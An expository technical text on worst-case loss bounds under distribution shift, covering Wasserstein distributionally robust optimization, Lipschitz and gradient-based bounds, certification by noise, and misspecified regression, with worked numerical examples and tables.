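Bounds based on density ratios are useless for shifts like the slightly darkened photographs. A bound for this kind of shift has to use how far the cases moved and how fast the loss can change with distance. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss is the most it can change per unit of distance, so $|\ell(z')-\ell(z)|\le L\,\text{dist}(z',z)$ for any two cases.

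The bound takes one line to prove. Pair the cases of Q with the cases of P in the way that gives the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z_Q)-\ell(Z_P)]\le L\,\mathbb{E}[\text{dist}(Z_Q,Z_P)]=L\,W_1(Q,P).$$

If the loss averages $\mu$ under P, the worst-case loss at radius $r$ is therefore at most $\mu+Lr$. This bound does not depend on the units of the inputs. For example, recording pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every distance, including $r$, by 255 and divides $L$ by 255, so $Lr$ stays the same.

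### When the bound is exact

If the $W_1$ radius is 0.1, an adversary could move every case by 0.1, 1% of the cases by 10, or one case in a million by 100,000, because the average distance moved is 0.1 each time. The adversary can pick a few cases and move them to wherever the loss rises most per unit of distance, even if that place is far from all the data. The steepest slope can therefore determine the worst case even at a very small radius.

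Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, give two conditions under which the worst-case loss equals $\mu+Lr$. Either one is enough:

- Starting from some case $z_0$, the average slope of the loss toward ever more distant cases approaches $L$.
- The average slope from some case $z_0$ to cases at least a fixed distance away reaches $L$, and P gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of $z_0$, however small.

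Under the first condition, the line is exact at every radius, although usually no single Q attains it. The adversary approaches it by moving a smaller and smaller share of cases farther and farther. Any convex loss on an unbounded space satisfies this condition, because the slope of a convex function never falls as one moves outward along a ray, so the steepest slope found anywhere continues to infinity.

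The second condition covers bounded spaces, but there the equality can't hold at every radius. If cases are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the loss is $z$ itself, the mean loss is 0.5 and $L$ is 1. The formula then gives 1.1 at radius 0.6, although no case has a loss above 1. The condition does guarantee that the curve starts with slope $L$. How long it keeps that slope depends on how much probability lies near $z_0$.

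For example, let the loss be 0 up to the point 10, rise at a rate of 5 to reach 5 at 11, and stay at 5 beyond that. The Lipschitz constant is 5. If every training case sits at 0, the adversary does best by moving cases 11 units, which raises the loss on each by 5, so the worst-case loss grows at a rate of only about 0.45. If 0.1% of the training cases sit at 10 instead, the worst-case loss first grows at a rate of 5, but all of those cases have moved to 11 by a radius of 0.001, and the rate then falls back to about 0.45. At radius 0.1, the worst-case loss is about 0.05, while the Lipschitz bound is 0.5.

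Linear predictors often meet the first condition. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, consider a prediction $\beta^\top x$ and a loss whose steepest slope $L_\ell$ occurs for extreme predictions. If only the inputs can move and the class labels stay fixed, the worst-case loss is exactly

$$V(r)=\mu+r\,L_\ell\,\lVert\beta\rVert_*,$$

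where $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ is the largest change in the prediction per unit of input distance. This covers logistic regression and support vector machines. In a regression where the recorded outcomes can move as well, $\max(\lVert\beta\rVert_*,1)$ replaces $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$. With absolute error as the loss, a model with coefficient norm 2 has slope 2. A model with norm 0.5 has slope 1, because shifting the outcomes then does more damage than shifting the inputs.

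An earlier proof by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues required the loss to be convex. Gao and colleagues removed that requirement and pointed out that the formula fails for classification if the distance between different labels is finite.

### Higher-order distances and the gradient of the loss

The Wasserstein distance of order $k$, written $W_k$, is the $k$-th root of the average $k$-th power of the distance moved. A higher order penalizes long moves more heavily. At radius 0.1, an adversary who moves 1% of the cases can move them 10 units under $W_1$ but only 1 unit under $W_2$. As $k$ goes to infinity, the constraint becomes that no case may move more than $r$. Liu and colleagues note that this limiting case is the adversarial risk studied with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors.

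Because long moves are expensive, the slope of the loss near the data matters more than the steepest slope anywhere. For $k=2$ this follows from a Taylor expansion. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the case, and suppose the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance. Moving a case by $\Delta$ then raises its loss by at most $g(z)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12H\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Averaging over cases and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

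$$V(r)\le\mu+r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\lVert g\rVert^2}+\tfrac12Hr^2.$$

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove that the linear term is exact for small $r$ and extend this result to every order $k>1$. The initial slope is $(\mathbb{E}_P\lVert g\rVert^q)^{1/q}$ with $q=k/(k-1)$. Their theorem requires a differentiable loss whose gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the data. Liu and colleagues show that the error of the linear approximation is at most of order $r^2$ when $k\ge2$ and $r^k$ when $k$ is between 1 and 2.

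Suppose the gradient has size 10 on 1% of cases and 0.1 on the rest.

| Distance | Initial slope of the worst-case curve | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | Steepest slope that can be exploited | at least 10 |
| $W_2$ | Root-mean-square gradient on the data | 1.0 |
| $W_\infty$ | Average gradient size on the data | 0.2 |

The same model therefore looks fifty times as fragile in $W_1$ as in $W_\infty$. Both figures are correct, but they assume different limits on the shift, since $W_1$ bounds the average distance that inputs move and $W_\infty$ bounds the maximum.

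If the gradient is zero on all the data, the linear term vanishes and the loss grows quadratically in $W_2$. This happens whenever a smooth loss that cannot be negative equals zero on every training case, since each of those cases is then a minimum. (The gradient here is with respect to the case. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which vanishes when training reaches an optimum, is a separate matter.)

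Bartl and colleagues also apply their theorem to the price of a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The standard Black–Scholes formula assumes that the future share price is log-normal. For a share now worth 1, a purchase price of 1.2, one year to expiry and 20% volatility, it gives an option value of 0.0215. Their theorem gives an initial slope of 0.36 over all distributions with the same mean, so a $W_2$ radius of 0.01 can add about 0.0036, or 17%. Raising the volatility by 0.01 moves the distribution by almost the same distance but adds only 0.0029. The extra sensitivity comes from distributions that are not log-normal, which are left out when only the volatility is varied.

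### Linear regression with squared loss

For a linear model with squared loss, the whole $W_2$ curve has a simple formula. Let the inputs move while the outcomes stay fixed. Liu and colleagues quote the result, which Blanchet and colleagues proved in 2019:

$$V(r)=\big(\sqrt{\mu}+r\lVert\beta\rVert_*\big)^2.$$

Here $\sqrt\mu$ is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. Moving an input by $\Delta$ changes the model's error on that case from $e$ to $e+\beta^\top\Delta$. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, and the root mean square of $\beta^\top\Delta$ is at most $r\lVert\beta\rVert_*$, which gives the formula as an upper bound. The adversary attains the bound by moving each input in the direction that enlarges its error, by a distance proportional to that error, so that every error grows by the same factor.

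Suppose the root-mean-square error is 1 and the coefficient norm is 2.

| $W_2$ radius | Worst-case loss | Linear approximation, $1+4r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 5.0 |

At radius 0.1, every error is 20% larger than before the shift, and the linear approximation is nearly right. By radius 1, the quadratic part contributes as much as the linear part. A model with no error before the shift would have only the quadratic part, $4r^2$.

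The choice of norm can matter as much as the radius. Suppose the model has 100 inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.2. If distance is Euclidean, the relevant coefficient norm is 2, as in the table. If distance is the largest change in any single input, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 20. A radius of 0.1 then raises the loss from 1 to 9, rather than to 1.44, because small changes in all 100 inputs can add up.

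The worst-case squared error over a $W_1$ ball is infinite at any positive radius, as was the worst-case squared distance from zero earlier. At radius 0.1, moving 1% of the inputs by 10 units along the worst direction adds about 4 to the mean squared error, and moving 0.01% by 1,000 units adds about 400. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that the worst-case loss is finite only if the order of the Wasserstein distance is at least the power at which the loss grows.

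A developer can keep a $W_1$ bound finite either by justifying a limit on the inputs, such as the range of a sensor, or by changing the loss. The Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for errors up to a threshold $\tau$ and linear beyond it, so its slope never exceeds $\tau$. For a linear model with moving inputs, the worst-case Huber loss grows at the rate $\tau\lVert\beta\rVert_*$. This doesn't help a developer who cares about squared error, because the large errors remain and the Huber loss only gives them less weight.

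Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, study a formula that includes both the straight line and the parabola. If the loss is the $k$-th power of a non-negative function with Lipschitz constant $L$, then in a ball of order $k$

$$V(r)\le\big(\mu^{1/k}+Lr\big)^k,$$

with equality under further conditions that resemble those of Liu and colleagues. Setting $k=1$ gives $\mu+Lr$. Setting $k=2$ with the absolute error as the function gives the regression formula.

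Statisticians often penalize large coefficients to discourage overfitting. In the cases these formulas cover, the penalty is exactly the most that displaced inputs could add to the loss. Kuhn and colleagues note that many popular penalties can be interpreted this way.

### A classifier whose error saturates

The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound $\mu+Lr$ is useless. The worst-case curve is still finite, and it is easy to compute if we know the distance from each case to the boundary.

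Suppose five equally weighted cases, all correctly classified, lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 from the boundary. To cause as many errors as possible, the adversary moves the nearest case across first. This shifts a fifth of the probability by 0.1, which uses $0.2\times0.1=0.02$ of the $W_1$ budget. Moving the other cases across, in order of distance, uses a further 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.30. Under $W_2$, the amount used is the square root of the probability-weighted sum of squared distances. Under $W_\infty$, a case can cross once the radius reaches its distance from the boundary.

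| Worst-case error | $W_1$ radius | $W_2$ radius | $W_\infty$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.5 |

The $W_1$ curve is straight between consecutive rows, because the adversary can move part of a case's probability. Its first segment has slope 10 and its last has slope 0.67. It levels off at $r = 0.60$, the average distance to the boundary. The $W_2$ curve starts quadratically, as $100r^2$, and the $W_\infty$ curve rises in steps.

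Lipschitz bounds can reproduce the $W_1$ curve if a smoother loss replaces the 0–1 loss. One such loss is a ramp that assigns each correctly classified case $\max(0,\,1-\gamma d)$, where $d$ is its distance from the boundary. The ramp is never below the 0–1 loss and has slope $\gamma$, so the error at radius $r$ is at most the average ramp loss plus $\gamma r$. With $\gamma=10$, the five cases have an average ramp loss of 0 and the bound is $10r$, which is exact up to radius 0.02. With $\gamma=2.5$, the average is 0.25 and the bound is $0.25+2.5r$, which gives 60% at radius 0.14 and is exact there.

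Taking the lowest bound over all $\gamma$ gives the exact curve at every radius. This is a case of a general duality result that most of this literature relies on:

$$V(r)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma r^k+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z')-\gamma\,\text{dist}(z',Z)^k\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

One can think of $\gamma$ as a penalty on movement. For each training case, the inner term moves the input to the point where the loss minus the penalty is largest, and the outer minimum selects the $\gamma$ at which the adversary uses exactly the budget. This reduces the search over all distributions to a search over one number. With squared loss and $k=1$, the loss grows faster with distance than the penalty does, whatever the value of $\gamma$, so the expression is infinite.

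Real data sets have many more than five cases, and some of them lie very close to the boundary. Suppose the correctly classified cases have density $h$ per unit of distance there. Moving all of those within a small distance $s$ across the boundary adds $hs$ to the error and requires a $W_1$ radius of $\tfrac12hs^2$, so the added error at radius $r$ is $\sqrt{2hr}$. If 5% of cases lie within 0.1 of the boundary, evenly spread, a radius of 0.0025 is enough to misclassify all of them. Because of the square root, the curve is vertical at $r=0$, as it was for the smooth divergences. There, the error rose because existing failures could become more common, whereas here it rises because cases that the classifier gets right become failures.

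### Lipschitz constants of neural networks

For a linear model, $L$ follows directly from the coefficients. For a neural network, finding $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every network. An example of the difficulty is a network of rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear as long as the same units are active, but the number of possible patterns of active units grows exponentially with the number of units.

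Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, one per layer, gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and takes little computation. Liu and colleagues use a bound of this type to control the networks in their theorems. The bound can be far too high, because multiplying the norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

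The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than a network's Lipschitz constant. Two rectified units can pass on a number $x$ unchanged, since $x=\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$. A network of ten such layers outputs its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But each subtraction has norm 2 in the measure that Liu and colleagues use, so the product of the norms is $2^{10}=1024$ for ten layers and about a million for twenty.

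Overestimating $L$ by this much makes a certificate far too weak. A developer who cannot compute a network's distance to the decision boundary can divide the margin of its output score by $L$ to get a distance within which the prediction cannot change. If $L$ is 1,024 times too high, these distances are 1,024 times too short. For the five cases above, the certificate would then allow for 100% error at a radius of 0.0006 instead of 0.60. Such looseness is consistent with the comparison by Weber and colleagues, in which Wasserstein certificates weakened as the networks became wider or deeper.

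Bartl and colleagues propose measuring a network's sensitivity by the average size of its gradient on the data. This average is much easier to compute than $L$, since the software that trains networks already computes gradients, and it doesn't depend on any particular method of finding adversarial examples. However, it is the slope of the curve at radius zero, not an upper bound at any positive radius. Turning it into a bound requires a limit $H$ on how fast the gradient changes, but in a network of rectified units the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

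### Adding noise to obtain a known slope

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) observe that the Lipschitz constants required by earlier bounds become extremely large in deep networks. They avoid estimating $L$ by adding random noise to the input before each prediction and bounding the accuracy of the network with this noise included.

The argument works for any network. Consider two inputs a distance $d$ apart. After Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the two noisy inputs have distributions that overlap, and their total variation distance is

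$$\psi(d)=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance of a correct answer therefore differs by at most $\psi(d)$ between the two inputs, whatever the network does with them. Now pair the cases of P and Q as before and average over the pairs. Because $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. Within a $W_1$ radius $r$, accuracy falls by at most $\psi(r)$.

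| Radius as a multiple of $\sigma$ | Largest possible fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 19.7 points |
| 1 | 38.3 points |
| 2 | 68.3 points |

The curve starts with slope $0.4/\sigma$ and then flattens. More noise makes the curve flatter but also makes the inputs harder to classify, so the developer gives up accuracy on P to limit the losses on Q.

A shift can attain the bound, but only at a particular starting accuracy. If every case lies half a radius from a flat boundary on the correct side, moving each case straight across by the full radius produces exactly the fall in the table. At $r=\sigma$, accuracy drops from 69% to 31%. In a system that starts at 95%, most cases are much farther from the boundary, and $\psi$ doesn't account for that distance.

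Kumar and colleagues test the method on CIFAR-10 with changes in colour balance, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. They measure distance by the strength of the transformation needed to turn one image into another, and they add the noise to the settings that control that strength. A visible colour change that alters every pixel can therefore count as a short distance. A change that no setting of the transformation could produce has infinite distance, so the certificate for hue gives no protection against blur. The certificate also requires the labels to stay the same.

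They compare the certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of two ordinary networks, one trained with noise and one without. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of the network trained without noise. It was also fairly close to the measured accuracy of the one trained with noise, and almost equal to it for hue. This is a strong result for a worst-case guarantee, because the accuracies were measured on random transformations, and adversarially chosen ones could have lowered them further.

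The same theorem covers deliberate attacks. Most earlier certificates applied the same limit to the change in every input, whereas a $W_1$ radius limits only the average change, so the attacker can change vulnerable inputs more than others. Kumar and colleagues also apply the theorem to "unlearnable" data sets, which their publishers alter slightly so that models trained on them fail on clean data. If the alterations are small on average, a network trained with enough noise has a guaranteed minimum accuracy on clean data, which limits how well the alterations can protect the data.

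### Excess loss under ordinary and robust training

The bounds so far limit the loss of a fixed system, not its excess loss. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss for several ways of training. Let $J_P$ and $J_Q$ be the lowest expected losses that any allowed decision achieves on P and Q. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the data, and its excess loss on Q satisfies

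$$\text{Regret}_Q\le L\,W_1(P,Q)+(J_P-J_Q)+\text{sampling error},$$

where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant that holds for every allowed decision. The sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of training cases $n$. An earlier bound for one of the robust methods had an error of order $n^{-1/d}$ for data with $d$ dimensions. With a million cases in 100 dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.87, so more data would hardly have improved it.

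Li and colleagues show with a small example that the linear term can be exact. A decision $x$ between 0 and 1 has loss $|1-xz|$ on a case $z$, and every training case is $z=1$. Ordinary training selects $x=1$, which has zero loss. If every deployed case is $z=1.5$, the loss of $x=1$ is 0.5, while $x=2/3$ would have had none, so the excess loss is 0.5 and equals the bound. If every deployed case is instead $z=0.5$, a shift of the same size, the loss of $x=1$ is again 0.5, but no allowed decision does better, so the excess loss is zero. The bound is also zero, because $J_P-J_Q$ is $-0.5$.

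The paper compares ordinary training with two robust methods. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst-case loss within a chosen radius. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable training loss at a tolerance $\epsilon$ above the minimum, then minimizes the rate at which loss can exceed that level per unit of $W_1$. In the example, robust optimization with any radius below 1 also selects $x=1$, while robust satisficing with $\epsilon=0.1$ selects $x=0.9$.

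| Deployed cases | Excess loss of $x=1$ | Excess loss of $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.10 |
| All at 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| All at 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues prove upper bounds for both methods. These bounds have a smaller term for the shift than the bound for ordinary training, but they add a term for the excess loss that robustness itself can cause. They interpret the smaller term as an advantage of robust methods. This comparison is limited because a method with a higher upper bound can still have a lower loss. In the row for 1.5, robust satisficing has a higher bound than ordinary training (0.55 versus 0.50) but a lower excess loss.

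The bound for robust optimization is lower than the one for ordinary training only if the best decision on P is less sensitive to displacement than the constant $L$ for the whole class implies. But ordinary training finds that same decision when data are plentiful, and using the decision's own sensitivity in place of $L$ lowers the bound for ordinary training by at least the difference between the two bounds. Sampling error aside, the theorem therefore doesn't show that robust optimization has a better guarantee. Any real advantage has to come from selecting a better decision.

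That advantage is small when the shift is small. Bartl and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and Wasserstein distances of order above 1, optimizing for the worst case does not reduce the initial slope of the worst-case curve, provided that ordinary training has a single best decision. As the radius shrinks to zero, the reduction in worst-case loss becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of the radius.

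Ordinary training does have an excess loss in experiments with large shifts. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, routed traffic through a model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions, 76 links, and travel times that depended on uncertain conditions such as weather. On the training data, the robust routing had a loss of about 218,000, which was worse than the ordinary routing. On shifted data, the average loss was 1.04 million for the robust routing and 1.92 million for the ordinary one. The best possible routing would do at least as well as the robust one, so the excess loss of ordinary training was at least 0.88 million.

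This shift was constructed to stress ordinary training, and the robust method's settings were tuned by validation, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about traffic in general. A second problem was to find the minimum-weight tree connecting 50 points when the weights of links interact. Robust training again did better on shifted data on average, but the gain varied considerably between instances. According to the paper, ordinary training can already cope well with moderate shifts when tight constraints leave few possible solutions.

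Li and colleagues find that robust optimization does better when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the size can serve directly as the radius. Robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size. In their inventory problem, where demand rises by an uncertain amount, this advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the developer had overestimated the shift.

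For neural networks, limiting $L$ has a cost of its own. Liu and colleagues analyze networks trained by robust optimization with a cap $K$ on the product of the weight norms. Apart from constants and sampling error, their bound on the excess worst-case loss is

$$K^{-\alpha/(d+1)}+rK,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the true relation. A low cap keeps the second term small but leaves the network too stiff to follow the relation, which makes the first term large. The best compromise gives a bound of order $r^{\alpha/(\alpha+d+1)}$. With ten inputs and $\alpha=1$ the exponent is 1/12, so a radius a thousand times smaller lowers this part of the bound by only 44%. The real trade-off may be milder, since the product of the norms can greatly exceed a network's actual slope.

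## A regression whose model class cannot express the truth

When a network is too inflexible to fit the true relation, its model class is misspecified. Every available model is wrong somewhere, and ordinary training tolerates large errors on inputs that are rare in the training data. If those inputs become common in deployment, the loss can rise many times over, and more training data doesn't help. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) calls this misspecification amplification and derives how large it can be.

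The setting is covariate shift with a density ratio of at most $C$, and the learner has no information about Q. The average output at input $x$, written $f^*(x)$, is the same under P and Q. The model class contains a model $\bar f$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$ at every input. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and $f^*(x)$, which leaves out the noise in individual outputs, so the loss of $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ under every Q.

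With unlimited data, least squares selects the model $\hat f$ with the lowest loss on P. Its loss on Q then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(\hat f-f^*)^2]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\hat f-f^*)^2]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\bar f-f^*)^2]\le C\varepsilon^2.$$

The first inequality is the density-ratio bound that capped a classifier's error at $Ce$. The middle one holds because $\hat f$ does at least as well as $\bar f$ on P, and the last one holds because $\bar f$ is close to the truth everywhere.

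For $n$ training cases and a class of $|\mathcal F|$ models, with outputs and predictions between −1 and 1, the paper proves that with probability $1-\delta$ the loss on Q is at most

$$C\left(3\varepsilon^2+\frac{56\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n}\right).$$

The term with $n$ is the usual error from limited data. The factor $C$ in front of it means that the shift divides the effective sample size by $C$, which a developer can offset by collecting more data. The $\varepsilon^2$ term stays the same however large $n$ becomes.

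### Two models that tie in training

Amortila and colleagues construct a class of two models to show that loss can grow in proportion to $C$. In an example with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=25$, the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each output is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so $f^*$ is 0.5 everywhere. The good model always predicts 0.6. The bad model predicts 1.0 for inputs below 0.04 and 0.5 for all others.

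The good model is off by 0.1 on every case, so its training loss is 0.01. The bad model is off by 0.5 on 4% of cases and exactly right on the rest, so its training loss is $0.04\times0.25$, which is also 0.01. If the bad model predicts 0.999 instead of 1.0 on those cases, its training loss is slightly lower than the good model's, and least squares with unlimited data selects it.

Now suppose that every deployed input is below 0.04. These inputs have become 25 times as probable, which is the most that $C$ allows. The bad model's loss is 0.25 and the good model's is still 0.01, so least squares has an excess loss of 0.24. The two models have the same training loss but very different worst-case loss curves:

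| Density ratio C | Worst-case loss, good model | Worst-case loss, bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

This bad model's worst-case loss reaches $C\varepsilon^2$ for $C$ up to 25 and then levels off, because by then the model gets every deployed case wrong. The general construction puts an error just below $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ on a share $1/C$ of the training cases. It works whenever $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$, so the bound is tight over that range. The bound cannot stay tight as $C$ grows indefinitely, because bounded outputs and predictions also bound the squared error.

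Some obvious remedies fail. One is to let the learner blend the two models, as the star algorithm does. The blend with the lowest training loss is an equal mixture, which predicts 0.8 in the critical region. Its deployment loss of 0.09 is better than 0.25, but for large $C$ the loss still grows as $\tfrac14C\varepsilon^2$. Another remedy is to minimize the largest training error instead of the average squared error, but noise can make this fail. If an output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 0.25 is off by 0.75 when the output is 1. A prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so minimizing the largest error favors 0.5 over the correct prediction.

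### Disagreement-based regression

The bad model ties with the good one only because it is exactly right on 96% of the training cases, where the good model is off by 0.1. Amortila and colleagues remove this advantage by ignoring cases on which two models nearly agree. Their method, disagreement-based regression, selects

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

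The calculation has four steps:

1. Pair a candidate $f$ with a rival $g$, and keep only the training cases on which their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$, normally $3\varepsilon$.
2. On those cases, add up the squared loss of $f$ and subtract that of $g$.
3. Repeat this for every rival, and give $f$ the largest difference as its score.
4. Select the candidate with the lowest score.

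Each pair keeps a different set of cases, and the noise can differ between sets. Subtracting the rival's loss corrects for this, as Agarwal and Zhang's regret criterion does.

In the example, $\tau$ is 0.3. The predictions differ by 0.4 for inputs below 0.04 and by 0.1 elsewhere, so only the 4% of inputs below 0.04 remain. With unlimited data, the bad model's score is $0.04\times(0.25-0.01)=0.0096$. The good model has lower loss than the bad one on these inputs, and comparing it with itself gives 0, so its score is 0 and the method selects it.

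The same reasoning works for any finite class. Wherever a model $f$ differs from $\bar f$ by at least $3\varepsilon$, $f$ is off by at least $2\varepsilon$, while $\bar f$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$. So $\bar f$ has the lower loss on every case that the comparison keeps, and its score is at most 0 against any other model. The selected model must score at least as well, so its score against $\bar f$ is also at most 0. With unlimited data, this is possible only if it differs from $\bar f$ by less than $3\varepsilon$ on essentially all inputs that P can produce. Its error there is then below $4\varepsilon$, and its squared error below $16\varepsilon^2$. Making some of these inputs more common can't raise the loss above that limit, so the bound doesn't depend on $C$.

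For finite data, the published bound is $17\varepsilon^2$ plus a term of order $C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$. A threshold of $2\varepsilon$ lowers the coefficient of $\varepsilon^2$ from 17 to 10, but the second term then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. According to the paper, the smallest possible coefficient is unknown.

The guarantee improves on the least-squares guarantee only if $C$ is greater than about 17. With $C=9$, the bad model would predict 0.8 on a ninth of the inputs. It would differ from the good model by only 0.2 there, so the filter would discard every case and both models would score 0. Like least squares, the method could then select the bad model, which has a deployment loss of $0.09=9\varepsilon^2$.

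The method requires $C$ to be finite, but the developer doesn't need to know $C$ or $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is unknown, a version in the paper tries a series of thresholds, each twice the last, and achieves nearly the same guarantee. Computation is a greater obstacle. A class of 1,000 models requires about a million comparisons, and a neural network has too many possible weight settings to list. Gradient descent is also difficult, because the filter makes the objective jump whenever a case enters or leaves the comparison. Amortila and colleagues write that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable.

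They also apply the filter to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions to take from a fixed log of past actions and rewards. Here $C$ is the greatest factor by which a candidate policy could make any pair of situation and action more common than it is in the log. The standard method can lose reward in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, and the filtered one only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The square root appears because lost reward is proportional to the error, not its square. If $C$ is 25, amplification multiplies the loss by five. The improvement depends on how one measures the log's coverage. Under a weaker condition, which limits only how much the average gap between models can grow, lower bounds from earlier work show that amplification is unavoidable.

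### Closeness on average is not enough

Everything above relies on $\bar f$ being close to the truth at every input. Suppose the developer knows only that some model in the class has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ on P. The bad model satisfies this condition, so the class might contain only the bad model. Any method that must choose from the class then has a deployment loss of 0.25, regardless of the filter or the amount of data.

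A developer who estimates $\varepsilon^2$ from a test set is in this weaker position, because a test loss is an average. Theorems about neural network approximation usually bound the error at every input. They show that a good network exists, but least squares may still select a different one.

### A straight line fitted to a parabola

To see what can happen on inputs that P never produces, let the truth be $y=x^2$, the training inputs be uniform between −1 and 1, and the model class be all straight lines. By symmetry, the least-squares line is horizontal. Its height is the average of $x^2$ over the training inputs, so it predicts $\tfrac13$ everywhere.

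In deployment, the whole interval moves to the right by $s$. An input is now $u+s$, with $u$ uniform between −1 and 1, and the error on it is

$$(u+s)^2-\tfrac13=\big(u^2-\tfrac13\big)+2su+s^2.$$

The three parts are uncorrelated, and the first two average to zero, so their mean squares add:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(\hat f-f^*)^2]=s^4+\tfrac43s^2+\tfrac4{45}.$$

The constant $\tfrac4{45}$ is the loss before the shift. It is also the loss of the best line for the shifted inputs, since the best line fits a parabola equally well on any interval of length 2. The other two terms are therefore the excess loss.

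| Shift s | Inputs outside the training interval | Squared error | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.089 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.485 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.42 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 100% | 21.4 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 10,133 | 10,133 |

The quartic term exceeds the quadratic one once the shift $s$ passes about 1.15. For large shifts, doubling $s$ multiplies the error by about 16.

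$C$, KL and chi-squared are infinite for every $s$ above zero, so they are the same for a shift of 0.1 as for a shift of 10. Total variation is $s/2$ until the intervals separate at $s=2$, and then it stays at 1 while the error keeps growing. The Wasserstein distance between the inputs is always $s$, so it is the natural horizontal axis here.

These values follow only one kind of shift, so they are not a worst-case curve. Moving every input to the right by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.089 to 0.102. If an adversary could move each input by up to 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss more, the loss would reach 0.159. Moving all the inputs together raises the loss slowly at first because the training errors are symmetric, so the error removed at the left-hand end initially offsets the error added at the right. An adversary constrained in $W_1$ or $W_2$ distance could make the loss infinite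 at any positive radius, since the squared error grows as the fourth power of the input.

The quartic growth also depends on the truth's values outside the training interval. If the truth followed $x^2$ up to 1 and stayed at 1 after that, the training data would be the same, but the squared error would never exceed $\tfrac49$. No training method, including disagreement-based regression, could tell these two cases apart. Adding parabolas to the model class would remove the error in the original case but create an error in the other.

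### Linear and kernel models within the training range

As long as the inputs stay between −1 and 1, distribution shift amplifies the fitted line's error only mildly. The line with the smallest maximum error against the parabola is $y=\tfrac12$, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The least-squares line is off by at most $\tfrac23$, so its squared error is at most $\tfrac49$ under any Q in the interval, however large $C$ is. The general bound $C\varepsilon^2$ already exceeds this at $C=2$.

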